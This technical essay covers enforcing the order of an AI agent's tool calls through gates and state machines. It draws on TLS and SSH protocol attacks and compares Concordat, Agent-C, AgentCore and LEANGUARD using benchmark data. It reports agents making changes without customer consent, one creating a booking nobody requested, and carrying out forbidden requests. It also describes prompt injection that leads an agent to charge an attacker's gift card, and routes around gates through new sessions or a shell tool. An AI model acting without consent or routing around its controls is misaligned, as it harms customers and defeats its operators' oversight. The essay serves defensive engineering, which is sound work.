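Default deny applies to unknown tool calls, even though the rule tolerates unknown events. An application that drops an unknown event shows the user a little less, but an unknown tool call is a request to act. Returning an error also alerts somebody that the model may have invented the tool's name or that the developer may have forgotten to write a rule for it.

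The AG-UI rule is a better fit for events that the gate only observes, but dropping an unknown event is safe only if the event could not have restricted anything. Suppose the fraud team's system starts sending a new "partial hold" event. The gate has no rule for it, so it drops the event, logs a warning and keeps paying refunds that the fraud team believes it has stopped. The standard for the certificates that identify websites addresses this problem by letting the issuer mark an extension as critical. Software that does not recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate, but it may skip any other unknown extension. The fraud team's events could carry a similar mark, and the gate could stop payments whenever it receives a marked event that it does not recognise.

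### TLS software that accepted messages out of order

Versions of TLS before 1.3 also fixed the order of handshake messages. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), tested how well popular TLS libraries enforced this order. They generated "deviant traces" by skipping a required message, repeating an earlier one, or jumping from one variant of the handshake into another. Each trace was a valid beginning followed by one message the protocol does not allow at that point. A correct library accepts the valid beginning and answers the final message with an alert.

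The preprint reports how many test traces exposed a possible fault in each library. GnuTLS passed all 83 tests as a client. OpenSSL 1.0.1j failed 3 of 83 as a client and 6 of 94 as a server. Java's library failed 46 of 94 as a server, and the library in Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET, failed 34 of 38. Several of these failures were security holes, though not all.

Java's library gave each type of message a number and, with two exceptions, checked only that the numbers increased. This allowed for optional messages, but it also let the other side leave out required ones. An attacker could pose as a shop's website, send the shop's publicly available certificate and skip straight to the closing message. The client then treated the connection as secure and sent its data to the attacker unencrypted.

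Accepting extra sequences can do harm, even though honest servers never produce them and both sides check a code computed over the whole handshake at the end. Beurdouche and colleagues argue that a client that accepts an unplanned sequence is running a protocol nobody has analysed. In the Java attack, the missing messages were the ones that should have established the secret used to compute the final code. The client therefore checked the code against an empty secret, which the attacker could also use.

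OpenSSL had a fault much like the gap left when no state machine covers one of an agent's tools. The message that switches on new keys is formally not part of the handshake, so OpenSSL's state machines did not control it. Up to version 1.0.1g, the library accepted this message at any point after the server's greeting, so an attacker could send it early to both sides and make them set up weak keys.

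These libraries acted on an illegal message, which is worse than silently dropping it. If a Java client had discarded the premature closing message, it would have waited in vain for the missing ones, and the attack would have failed. The study is therefore strong evidence for checking the order of messages, but weaker evidence for returning an error instead of silently dropping an illegal one.

It does show that silent drops make testing harder. When a library gave no reply within a time limit, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had dropped the illegal message or accepted it, so they had to assume it had accepted it and flag the trace for inspection by hand. The faults had also gone unnoticed for years, because software that follows the protocol never sends the sequences that reveal them.

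### The SSH message that every receiver must ignore

Administrators use the Secure Shell protocol (SSH) to log in to remote computers. Its IGNORE messages carry no meaningful content and serve to disguise patterns in the traffic. The standard requires every receiver to accept them "at any time" and discard them. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker on the network could use this tolerance to delete messages from an encrypted connection without either side noticing.

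Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives. Once encryption is on, the check on every packet includes this count, so a missing packet makes the next check fail. But the count starts when the connection opens, before encryption, and SSH did not reset it when encryption began.

In an example from *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026), the attacker injects an IGNORE message to the client during the unprotected handshake. The client discards the message but raises its message count from 2 to 3, and the last handshake message raises it to 4. The server did not send the extra message, so it sends its first encrypted message with a count of 3 and its second with a count of 4. If the attacker removes the first, the client successfully checks the second against its own count of 4. The counts match from then on, so nothing later reveals the loss.

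An attacker can delete the message in which the server announces its optional security features. This could turn off a defence in OpenSSH 9.5 against inferring what users type from the timing of their keystrokes. The attack works only with some encryption methods, and 71.6% of the roughly 15 million servers that Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk scanned supported a vulnerable one.

SSH's IGNORE message advanced a counter that was part of the state, although it looked harmless because it does not advance the handshake. Under the definition in McNeile's thesis, a machine ignores an event only if the event never changes its state, so SSH software did not ignore IGNORE messages. The same test applies to a gate. If the gate counts calls to enforce a limit, it has to be clear whether refused and dropped calls count toward that limit.

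Tolerance was only one cause. The server's signature covered only selected parts of the handshake, so the extra message did not invalidate it, and the counts carried over into the encrypted phase. TLS verifies the whole handshake and restarts its counts when it switches to new keys. TLS 1.3 can therefore safely require receivers to drop one obsolete message, which remains in the protocol only so that older network equipment lets connections through.

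OpenSSH's developers responded with "strict key exchange", which Miller (2025) later wrote up as a draft standard in *SSH Strict KEX extension*. If both sides support it, they reset their counts when the new keys take effect. They also end the connection if they receive any message during the first key exchange that the exchange does not strictly need, including IGNORE, which is legal at other times.

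### How well developers enforced the stricter rule

In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested ten SSH servers that advertised support for strict key exchange. Their software sent each server many sequences built from 94 possible messages and inferred a state machine from the replies. Seven of the servers violated strict key exchange.

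Three of the seven let through at least one kind of forbidden or unknown message. The paper links this fault to blocklists, where a developer names the messages to reject and overlooks some. Two lifted the restriction before the exchange was over, and two enforced it for some methods of key exchange but not for others. (Tectia, one of the servers with gaps in its list, also accepted forbidden messages before the exchange began.)

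In the two most serious flaws, the server acted on requests that arrived too early. Tectia's server stored login requests that arrived during the handshake and processed them afterwards. An attacker with an account on the server could insert their own login request, so that the victim ended up working in the attacker's account. The SSH server in Erlang, a platform common in telecommunications, accepted command requests during the handshake and returned the output afterwards, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it without logging in.

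The fix protects a connection only when both halves are in place, and resetting the counts alone had made Tectia's flaw easier to exploit. Without the reset, each inserted message made the two counts differ, and the attacker had to delete another message to compensate. With the reset, an attacker could insert as many messages as the server would accept.

Deferral also made Bitvise's server difficult to analyse. The server stores messages that arrive while the two sides renew their keys, and every stored message created a new state. The states multiplied so quickly that the researchers had to cut the connection whenever their software reached that point.

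Bitvise and another server, libssh, recorded that an illegal message had arrived, continued the handshake and closed the connection only at the end. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues accept this design if it has no other faults, because a handshake with an illegal message never leads to a usable connection. However, the sender is notified of its mistake later than it could have been.

Many developers had trouble testing their own fixes, because their software could not produce the illegal sequences. The researchers used a simple method to generate them, inserting up to two arbitrary messages at every possible position in the normal sequence. This gave 133,011 sequences for a normal sequence of four messages. For the refund machine, with five events and the normal sequence VLPAR, the same method gives 556, including some repeats. One of them is VLPRAR, where the agent tries to pay too early.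 The gate should refuse the first R, then accept the A and the final R. If it doesn't accept the final R, the refused event has changed its state.

TLS and SSH abort the connection after an illegal message, but a gate should usually just refuse the event. The programs at both ends of a handshake are supposed to follow the order exactly, so an illegal message suggests a defect or an attack, and reconnecting is easy. When an agent makes a call too early, it is more likely to be an ordinary mistake that the model can correct once it gets the error, and aborting may lose useful work from the run. Aborting is better suited to events that no honest sender would produce, such as an approval that does not come from the approver's system.

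### When dropping is right

Networks lose messages, so senders repeat them, and the receiver may get the same message twice. TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, discards data it has already received but acknowledges it again, in case the first acknowledgement went missing.

A refund agent needs the same treatment. Suppose the gate accepts R in s4 and the bank pays, but the reply gets lost. The agent calls R again, and the machine, now in s5, refuses. This prevents a double payment, but the model receives only a refusal, so it may tell the customer that the refund failed or start a new one. A better gate recognises the repeated call and only returns the result of the original payment. Each call needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats it, so that the gate can distinguish a repeat from a second refund.

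Dropping an event without a reply is reasonable if the two sides agree on the state anyway. A manager who clicks "approve" twice already has what she wanted, so the gate can discard the second click in s4. Replies can also do harm. Thomson and Schinazi mention servers that keep no record of their connections and can't verify who sent a message. An attacker can flood such a server with faulty messages under a false return address, and the server's error messages then swamp the victim at that address. A gate seldom faces that problem, because its events come from the company's own model, staff and systems. It can also log every dropped event, so a developer can find the fault even if the sender isn't told.

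## Where the check sits: the tool list, the decoder or the gateway

A gate blocks an early payment after the model has written the call. A developer can also block it sooner, by leaving the payment tool off the list the model receives or by stopping the illegal call while the model is still writing it. Sikaroudi's *Concordat* changes the tool list. Agent-C, a framework from the University of Illinois, checks calls in the decoder, the software that picks the model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Amazon's AgentCore checks finished calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

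Suppose the refund agent is in s3, where it has proposed a refund that nobody has approved, and the model is about to pay.

### Withholding the tool

In *Concordat*, the model has no payment tool in s3. The table's only entry for that state is A, so the model can only write text or request approval. If it requests approval, a function supplied by the application asks a person, whose answer determines the machine's next state.

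In a *Concordat* protocol, the transition rule δ(s, a) gives a set of possible next states for action a in state s. A tool's result or a person's decision selects one of them during the run. When a developer defines an agent, the library builds its protocol and checks five conditions:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every defined δ(s, a) contains at least one state.
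4. Every state is reachable from s0.
5. Every state has a route to a final state.

The refund machine meets all five. The fraud hold machine fails the first, because it has no final state. Merging the two machines doesn't help, because final states must allow no actions and the fraud team could still place a hold after the payment. *Concordat* therefore suits tasks with a beginning and an end better than standing rules.

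On every turn, the library sends the model only the tools that the current state allows. It also turns off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state that the previous call left. If the model still calls a tool that isn't on its list, the library returns an error without running any of the tool's code.

A model can misinterpret a changing tool list. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the system prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and ended each tool result with a list of the actions now allowed.

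### Extending an agent without bypassing its rules

Programmers often build a new agent as a subclass of an existing one, so that the new agent inherits the existing tools and adds others. Another team might extend the refund agent with an "instant refund" tool that leads straight from s1 to s5. *Concordat* rejects that subclass as soon as the team defines it.

For every possible run of the subclass, the check deletes the actions the parent doesn't have. The remaining sequence must be legal for the parent. Whenever the subclass enters one of the parent's states, the remaining actions up to that point must also be able to bring the parent to the same state. In the example, deleting the instant refund leaves only V, which puts the parent in s1 while the subclass is in s5. The error message includes the shortcut and the route the parent requires. A subclass also can't add final states or turn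 a human's decision into an ordinary tool.

There can be infinitely many runs, so the library searches pairs (q, K), where q is the subclass's state and K is the set of states the parent could be in. An inherited action replaces K with the states the parent can reach from K by that action, and the check fails if there are none. A new action leaves K unchanged. If q is also one of the parent's states, it must belong to K, and K is then reduced to {q}. The search ends because there are finitely many pairs.

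Composed protocol machines have a similar property automatically, because each machine can block the others. A subclass can contain anything, so the library has to verify the property. The library compares actions and states but not what the tools do, so a subclass would pass the check even if it added a tool that pays out store credit in s1 and leaves the agent in s1.

### The airline experiment

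Sikaroudi tested *Concordat* on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The test agent had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It was allowed to do lookups in both states but make changes only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent to "confirmed", and any other message returned it to "chatting".

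τ-bench's simulated customers, played by another language model, readily say yes. To put the rule under pressure, Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. An agent could still complete every task by asking twice.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes | Runs passed |
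| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 50 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | *Concordat* | 0 of 128 | 0 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 26 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | *Concordat* | 0 of 50 | 0 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros are guaranteed because the gate and the measurement use the same keyword test for "yes". That test would also accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends using a button in real deployments. The more informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 unconfirmed changes by that agent. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or said something that didn't confirm the change. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead".

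In the first Haiku run, τ-bench gave full marks to most of the tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the database ended up in the expected state. But in one gpt-4.1 task, the violation did harm. A customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights told the agent to stop asking, and the agent created a new booking that nobody had requested.

With Haiku, the *Concordat* agent passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The standard agent passed 13 runs that the *Concordat* agent failed. In 11 of them, the standard agent broke the rule, while the *Concordat* agent transferred the customer to a human. Excluding those 11, the standard agent passed at most 101 runs while following the rule, compared with 105 for the *Concordat* agent.

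Before the gpt-4.1 run, Sikaroudi told the *Concordat* agent that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer the customer. It then transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The model and the prompt changed together, so it's unclear how much the new instructions helped. The experiment covers only one domain and few runs. Sikaroudi also had to repeat about two thirds of the gpt-4.1 tasks later because of a rate limit.

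The error path was hardly needed in the first Haiku run under pressure, because the model tried to make a change before a "yes" only once.

### Stopping the call while the model writes it

With Agent-C, the model can see the payment tool in s3 and begin a call to it, but the call never leaves the decoder. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a small language in which developers write rules such as "before paying, the agent must have obtained approval". Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". The payment rule becomes

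∀t (tool(t) = pay → ∃t′ < t such that tool(t′) = approve)

or, in words, every payment has an approval somewhere before it.

Agent-C also writes the trace so far and the proposed call as logical statements. For VLPR, the statements are that the first call verified the customer, the second looked up the order, the third proposed the refund and the fourth pays it. A program called a solver then searches for a way to make these statements and the rule true together. The rule requires an approval before position four, but other calls already fill the three earlier positions. No later call can change that, so Agent-C discards the proposed call. Tiffany and colleagues use the same prefix test for their automata.

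After a failed check, Agent-C deletes the tokens of the illegal call, backtracks to the point where the model chose the tool's name and lets it write another call, with a penalty on the rejected one. The new call might be a request for approval. In the published algorithm, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model writes it, but runs the solver only when all the arguments are complete. If the solver finds no answer within two minutes, the call doesn't count as legal. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool that records an error message for the model to read.

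Backtracking requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. For those models, Agent-C waits for the finished call, discards it if it is illegal and sends the whole prompt again with an error message. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way at temperature zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable output. An unchanged prompt would tend to produce the same illegal call, so the error message may be a large part of why a retry produces a different one.

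The Agent-C evaluation used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its "utility" score is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
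| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% throughout. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant with the written rules, so this figure mainly confirms that the software works and is weak evidence about the models. The proof also assumes that the trace is accurate. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", to record a customer's consent. Because the agent calls this tool itself, the model could apparently record a "yes" that the customer never gave.

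The gain in utility was large for Qwen3-32B, a small open model, and modest for the two commercial models. Over all 165 tasks, utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. On the airline tasks, Sonnet's conformance rose by 30 percentage points but its utility by only 1.5, so stopping the illegal calls seldom turned a failed task into a completed one.

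With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C had slightly lower utility on the airline tasks (35.8%) than AgentSpec (38.7%), an earlier system that checks calls against trigger rules. On the retail tasks, AgentSpec reached only 37.4%.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of the retail runs and 11.8% of the airline runs, while GPT-5 did so in 3.9% and 2.0%. With Agent-C, neither model carried out a forbidden request in any run.

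### Checking at a gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. Its gateway forwards an agent's calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. In 2026, AWS added temporal policies, which let the gateway allow or block a call based on the session's history. If the refund agent tries to pay in s3, the gateway finds no approval in that history and returns an error instead of forwarding the call.

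According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, developers write these rules in Dogwood, an extension of AWS's older policy language Cedar. Each policy permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. The gateway denies calls by default and allows a call only if a policy permits it and none forbids it. A condition can require that an event happened within a certain time, that something has remained true since an event, or that a count or sum stays below a limit. Conditions can cover at most the past 24 hours.

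Without the prefixes and resource fields that a real policy needs, the payment rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == "pay_refund", resource)
when temporal {
    !"pay_refund"::response
    since within 1h "approve_refund"::response{ output.approved: true }
};
```

One gateway rule permits a payment if somebody approved a refund within the last hour and no payment has gone through since. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that the gateway records a "request" event when it authorises a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds and an "error" when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. The current request is already in the history, so the rule has to check for an earlier payment response. If it checked for a payment request, each payment would block itself.

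The refund machine uses up an approval when it moves from s4 to s5, but an event stays in a history. If the only condition were "an approval happened within the last hour", the agent could pay repeatedly on one approval, which the "since" condition prevents.

The approval must also be in the agent's session history. The gateway identifies a session by its ID and the caller's identity together, so if a manager approved the refund under her own login, the gateway would record her approval in a separate session. The approval therefore has to be a tool that the agent calls, which sends the request to the manager and returns her answer. Without the check on "output.approved", a completed call would count as approval even if she had refused.

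The gateway allows a call if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does, so adding permits can only make the gateway looser and adding forbids can only make it stricter. A single forbid blocks a call much as one machine's refusal does in a protocol model. The banking example in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), at least in a reposted copy, uses a permit where it needs a forbid. One of its permits allows a trade if the market price is less than 30 seconds old, and another allows a trade of $25,000 or more only with an approval. With both installed and no forbids, a $30,000 trade with a fresh price would go through without approval. The approval rule should instead forbid trades of $25,000 or more that lack an approval.

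### When a session starts again

The application chooses the session ID and sends it with each request. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a new ID starts an empty history. "Only after" rules still hold, because the gateway refuses a payment in a session with no earlier approval. But a new session gets around "not after" rules, such as a ban on external messages after the agent has read patient records, and resets limits, such as three transfers per session. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a caller who chooses the session IDs. When the agent runs on AWS's own runtime, a signed token carries the ID from one step to the next, and the agent's code can't alter it.

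Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions. A refund in progress would lose its approval and the agent would have to start again, but the new rules would not be applied to actions taken before the change.

### How the three approaches compare

| | *Concordat* | Agent-C | AgentCore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Control of the tool list | Token probabilities, or repeated prompts | None |
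| What the model sees in s3 | No payment tool | The payment tool, but usually no sign of its rejected call | Usually the payment tool, then an error |
| Effect of an illegal attempt on the record | None | None, or a harmless error entry | An "error" event |
| Several calls at once | Switched off | One call at a time | One authorisation at a time per session |
| A tool that no rule mentions | Unavailable | Permitted | Denied |

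All three stop the illegal payment before the tool runs, so there is nothing to undo. In AgentCore, though, a refused call can become part of the state that later decisions depend on, because a policy can match the "error" event. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after the gateway denies a balance lookup.

Agent-C permits tools that no rule mentions, such as the forgotten tool for deleting customer records, because a logical rule about payments is true of any trace without payments.

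An AgentCore refusal gives the model little information. The example in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* reads "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement" and gives as the reason that no policy applies. It doesn't mention a missing approval. The gateway hides a tool only if the policies would always deny it, so the payment tool stays on the tool list.

Concurrent calls are hardest for the gateway. It authorises one request at a time within a session, but it finishes authorising a request before the tool has finished running. If the agent sends two payments in quick succession, the gateway could authorise both before it has recorded the first response, and both would use the same approval. AWS advises developers to wait for a response before sending a call that depends on it. A rule that counts payment requests would catch the second call even while the first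 is still running. Agent-C avoids this problem by writing one call at a time, but its guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

With Haiku, *Concordat* cost slightly less to run than the standard agent ($1.64 against $1.76 for the first run under pressure), which is consistent with it sending fewer tool descriptions. With gpt-4.1 it cost more ($3.47 against $3.13) because the conversations were longer. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds on the ordinary tasks.

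With access to token probabilities, Agent-C can backtrack instead of prompting the model again, which wastes fewer tokens. On the retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, it discarded 18 tokens per use of the model with backtracking and 257 with repeated prompts. Utility was 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompts. AWS charges for each authorisation request and lets customers measure the delay, but its documentation doesn't include a typical value.

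### Every consequential action has to pass the check

None of these methods can stop a payment sent by another route. Suppose the refund agent also has a tool for running commands on a computer that stores the bank's access key. The model can write a command that sends the payment directly to the bank. If the rules permit that tool, all three systems treat the command as an ordinary use of it, and the payment goes through without approval. Security engineers call the requirement that every access pass through the check "complete mediation".

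In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues for putting the check outside the agent. It says developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor, because prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) or the model's own errors can defeat rules in its prompt. Checks in the code of individual tools are harder to defeat, but they are hard to audit when scattered across many services. *Concordat* and Agent-C are also programs outside the model, but a developer can run them in the same process as the rest of the agent. Any other code in that process that holds the bank's key can then make payments without going through the check.

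A gateway has gaps too. AgentCore's policies apply only to traffic through its gateway, so they don't cover tools that the agent's own program runs locally. According to the documentation, policy checks apply only to MCP tools, and the gateway always allows access to MCP resources, which are data that a server offers for reading. An agent could therefore read customer data offered as a resource before verifying anyone's identity. Temporal policies also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different AWS account or region. If the gateway doesn't require callers to log in, everyone who uses the same session ID shares one history, so one caller's approval could allow another's payment.

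The most reliable way to meet the condition is to keep the bank's key away from the agent. If only the gateway can use the key, the bank rejects payments that arrive by any other route, including any the developer forgot about. This doesn't cover the model's messages to the customer, because they aren't tool calls. If a message promising a refund would bind the shop, the developer has to route it through the gateway too.

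## Rules that depend on data: which order, which amount, whose consent

The refund table accepts the following run:

V(customer 9), L(order 17), P(order 17, £40), A(order 17, £40), R(order 42, £400)

If a manager approves £40 on order 17 and the agent pays £400 on order 42, the gate still accepts the sequence VLPAR as a correct refund, because its table contains only the letters V, L, P, A and R. Keeping the bank's key at the gateway doesn't help, because the payment does go through the gateway. The sample AgentCore rule has the same gap, since any approval in the session satisfies it.

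To enforce rules that depend on data, the gate has to compare the data in one event with the data in another. It can run a separate state machine for each order, put conditions on call arguments, or check a logical formula against the order's history.

### One machine for each order

The gate can keep most of the table and run a separate copy for every order. An identity check belongs to a customer and not to an order, so V moves to a machine of its own, with one copy per customer. The copy for order o looks like this:

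| State of order o | L(o) | P(o) | A(o) | R(o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| new | looked up | | | |
| looked up | looked up | proposed | | |
| proposed | | | approved | |
| approved | | | | paid |
| paid | | | | |

Customer 9's machine starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" on V. It refuses payments on customer 9's orders until then.

In the run above, the machine for order 17 reaches "approved" and ignores the payment on order 42 because that event is outside its repertoire. The machine for order 42 is still in "new" and refuses the payment, so the composite refuses it. The gate can treat an order as new until an event involves it, then store one state for it, so it doesn't need to create a machine for every order in the shop's database.

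In logic, the same idea is a rule that begins "for every order o". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for such rules. Its checker collects the relevant values from the trace, substitutes each into the rule and checks the resulting rules separately. The checker adds each call to the trace before the call runs, so 42 is among the values even if the agent has never mentioned order 42 before. A checker that collected order numbers only from approvals would test the rule for order 17 alone and let the payment for order 42 through.

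Some limits, such as £500 in refunds per customer per day, cover several orders. The running total for such a limit belongs in the customer's state machine.

### Guards on arguments

The copies compare order numbers but not amounts, so the agent could still get approval for £40 on order 17 and then pay £400 on it. A guard is a condition that a transition places on an event's data. The machine stores values from earlier events in variables and compares later arguments with them:

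```
s1 -- L(o)    --> s2   store order := o
s2 -- L(o)    --> s2   store order := o
s2 -- P(o, a) --> s3   if o = order; store amount := a
s3 -- A(o, a) --> s4   if o = order and a = amount
s4 -- R(o, a) --> s5   if o = order and a = amount
```

This machine handles one refund at a time. A shop with several refunds in progress would store the amount in each order's own machine.

The Sapien policy engine generates guards of this kind for each task. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. It then permits a payment only if the recipient is a sender in last week's transactions and the amount also appears there. The guard has to test the recipient and the amount together, because separate tests would allow a payment to Alice of the amount that Bob sent.

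The same call can also fit a policy in more than one way. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, searching the inbox before each. A search for "Bob" could belong to either task, because the policy doesn't restrict the wording of searches. The engine therefore keeps both possibilities, each as a pair of a state and a set of stored values. After a second search, the agent forwards message 9. Only one of the pairs has the Acme invoice stored in the right place, so the engine discards the other.

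Guards can block legitimate calls when the data have an unexpected form. One of Sapien's generated policies required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy.

### Previous, once and since

A third way to write the rule is as a condition on the past. LEANGUARD, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, has three operators for this:

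- PREVIOUS p holds if the event just before this one satisfied p.
- ONCE p holds if some earlier event satisfied p.
- p SINCE q holds if some earlier event satisfied q and every event after it satisfied p.

An author can limit each operator to a time window. More importantly for refunds, the author can scope it to a person, a conversation or a resource such as an order. The gate deletes events outside that scope from the history before evaluating the operator. Suppose the agent looks up order 17, then order 42, and is about to propose a refund on order 17. The rule "the previous event was a lookup of this order" fails on the full history but holds on the history of order 17.

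In this style, the refund rule could read:

```
R(o, a) requires
    within order o:             (no payment) SINCE (approval of amount a)
    within the owner of o:      ONCE (identity verified)
```

The payment on order 42 fails because its history contains no approval. A second payment on order 17 also fails, because a payment has already occurred since the approval. The rule allows the identity check to happen at any point before the payment, so it permits sequences that the original table excluded.

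If we ignore amounts, the gate needs one bit per order to evaluate the SINCE condition. An approval sets the bit and a payment clears it. That bit is a two-state machine, so the SINCE condition and the state machine differ mainly in what a person has to write and review.

### How LEANGUARD decides on a call

A LEANGUARD policy has three kinds of rule. A permit marks a call as belonging to an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the call. For a proposed call with its evidence and history, let the applicable permits be p₁ to pₖ, the requirements r₁ to rₘ and the forbids f₁ to fₙ. The gate then decides as follows:

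allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ no evaluation error

If no permit applies, the first bracket is false, so the gate denies the call by default. A broad permit can't override a failed requirement. The refund policy could have a permit for the payment tool, requirements for ownership, approval and identity, and a forbid for customers under a fraud hold.

The last term covers missing evidence. LEANGUARD distinguishes a condition that is false from one it can't evaluate, and it denies the call if any relevant condition produces an error. Suppose the fraud system is down and the customer's record has no "hold" field. If the gate treated the missing field as "no hold", the forbid rule would not apply and the payment would go through.

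The evidence comes from the shop's systems, and text in a tool's output never counts, so injected text can't forge a confirmation. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a retail agent reads an injected note in a tool's output and tries to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate denies the call because it has no record of the customer confirming the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account.

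LEANGUARD also records each permitted call before the tool runs. Recording the call uses up its approval, so two quick payments can't share one approval as they can at the AgentCore gateway. If the call's outcome stays unknown, the record remains and the gate doesn't retry automatically.

### What the Lean proof establishes

Sankar and colleagues wrote the gate in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. They defined the meaning of the policy language a second time, using an existing library for temporal logic, and proved that the gate's decisions always match that definition. In that definition, the history runs from the newest event to the oldest, so ONCE and SINCE become the standard temporal logic operators "eventually" and "until". Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay any calls.

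The theorem rules out bugs in the evaluator, such as a SINCE that skips an event, but not mistakes in the policy. If the shop's policy does not tie the approval to the order, the gate will still pay £400 on order 42. The policies for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. An AI tool drafted them, and people corrected them by hand.

As with any gate, the guarantee holds only if the gate's information is accurate and no consequential call bypasses it. The guarantee also does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

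### LEANGUARD in tests

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks each. Without a guardrail, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policies forbid, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. The count may be higher, because replaying a run can't establish whether the customer had consented. With LEANGUARD, no forbidden call ran, as the design guarantees. Two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, left violations in 22 and 36 runs, neither significantly different from having no guardrail. The comparison favours LEANGUARD, however, because its own policies define what counts as a violation.

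The figure of 33 is low partly because the tools contain checks. The ungated agents also made 312 invalid calls, none of which changed any data.

Across the two sets of runs with LEANGUARD, the gate stopped 1,702 calls:

| Category | Stopped calls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid invocation | 551 | A telecom agent calls a tool that belongs to the customer's phone |
| Wrong current state | 157 | The agent cancels a flight that has already departed |
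| Missing earlier event | 411 | The agent cancels a flight before looking up its details |
| Authorisation failure | 572 | The agent changes another customer's order |
| Prohibited by policy | 313 | The agent cancels a non-refundable ticket |

Some calls belong to several categories, and another 72 stops were software faults. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy account for 164 of the calls with a missing earlier event. Among the authorisation failures, 338 were changes made without the customer's confirmation, and 268 concerned something the customer didn't own, which a state machine that tracks only tool names could not have caught. Task success fell from 72.7% without a gate to 70.9% or 68.9% with one, depending on whether denials came with an explanation.

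The researchers also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a platform that simulates attacks on agents. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections, in which the attacker addresses the agent, from 57.9% to 5.9%. It reduced the success rate of indirect injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads, from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

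The benign tasks failed mostly because the agent had permission to read the customer's records but not to change anything, so it could not book a trip, place a trade or send an email. Of 1,918 benign runs that succeeded without the gate and failed with it, 992 were medical cases in which the gate denied the patient's registration. Another 810 needed some other change for which the agent had no authority or approval. In 67, the gate stopped a call because it couldn't determine what the call would do, as with a general shell command.

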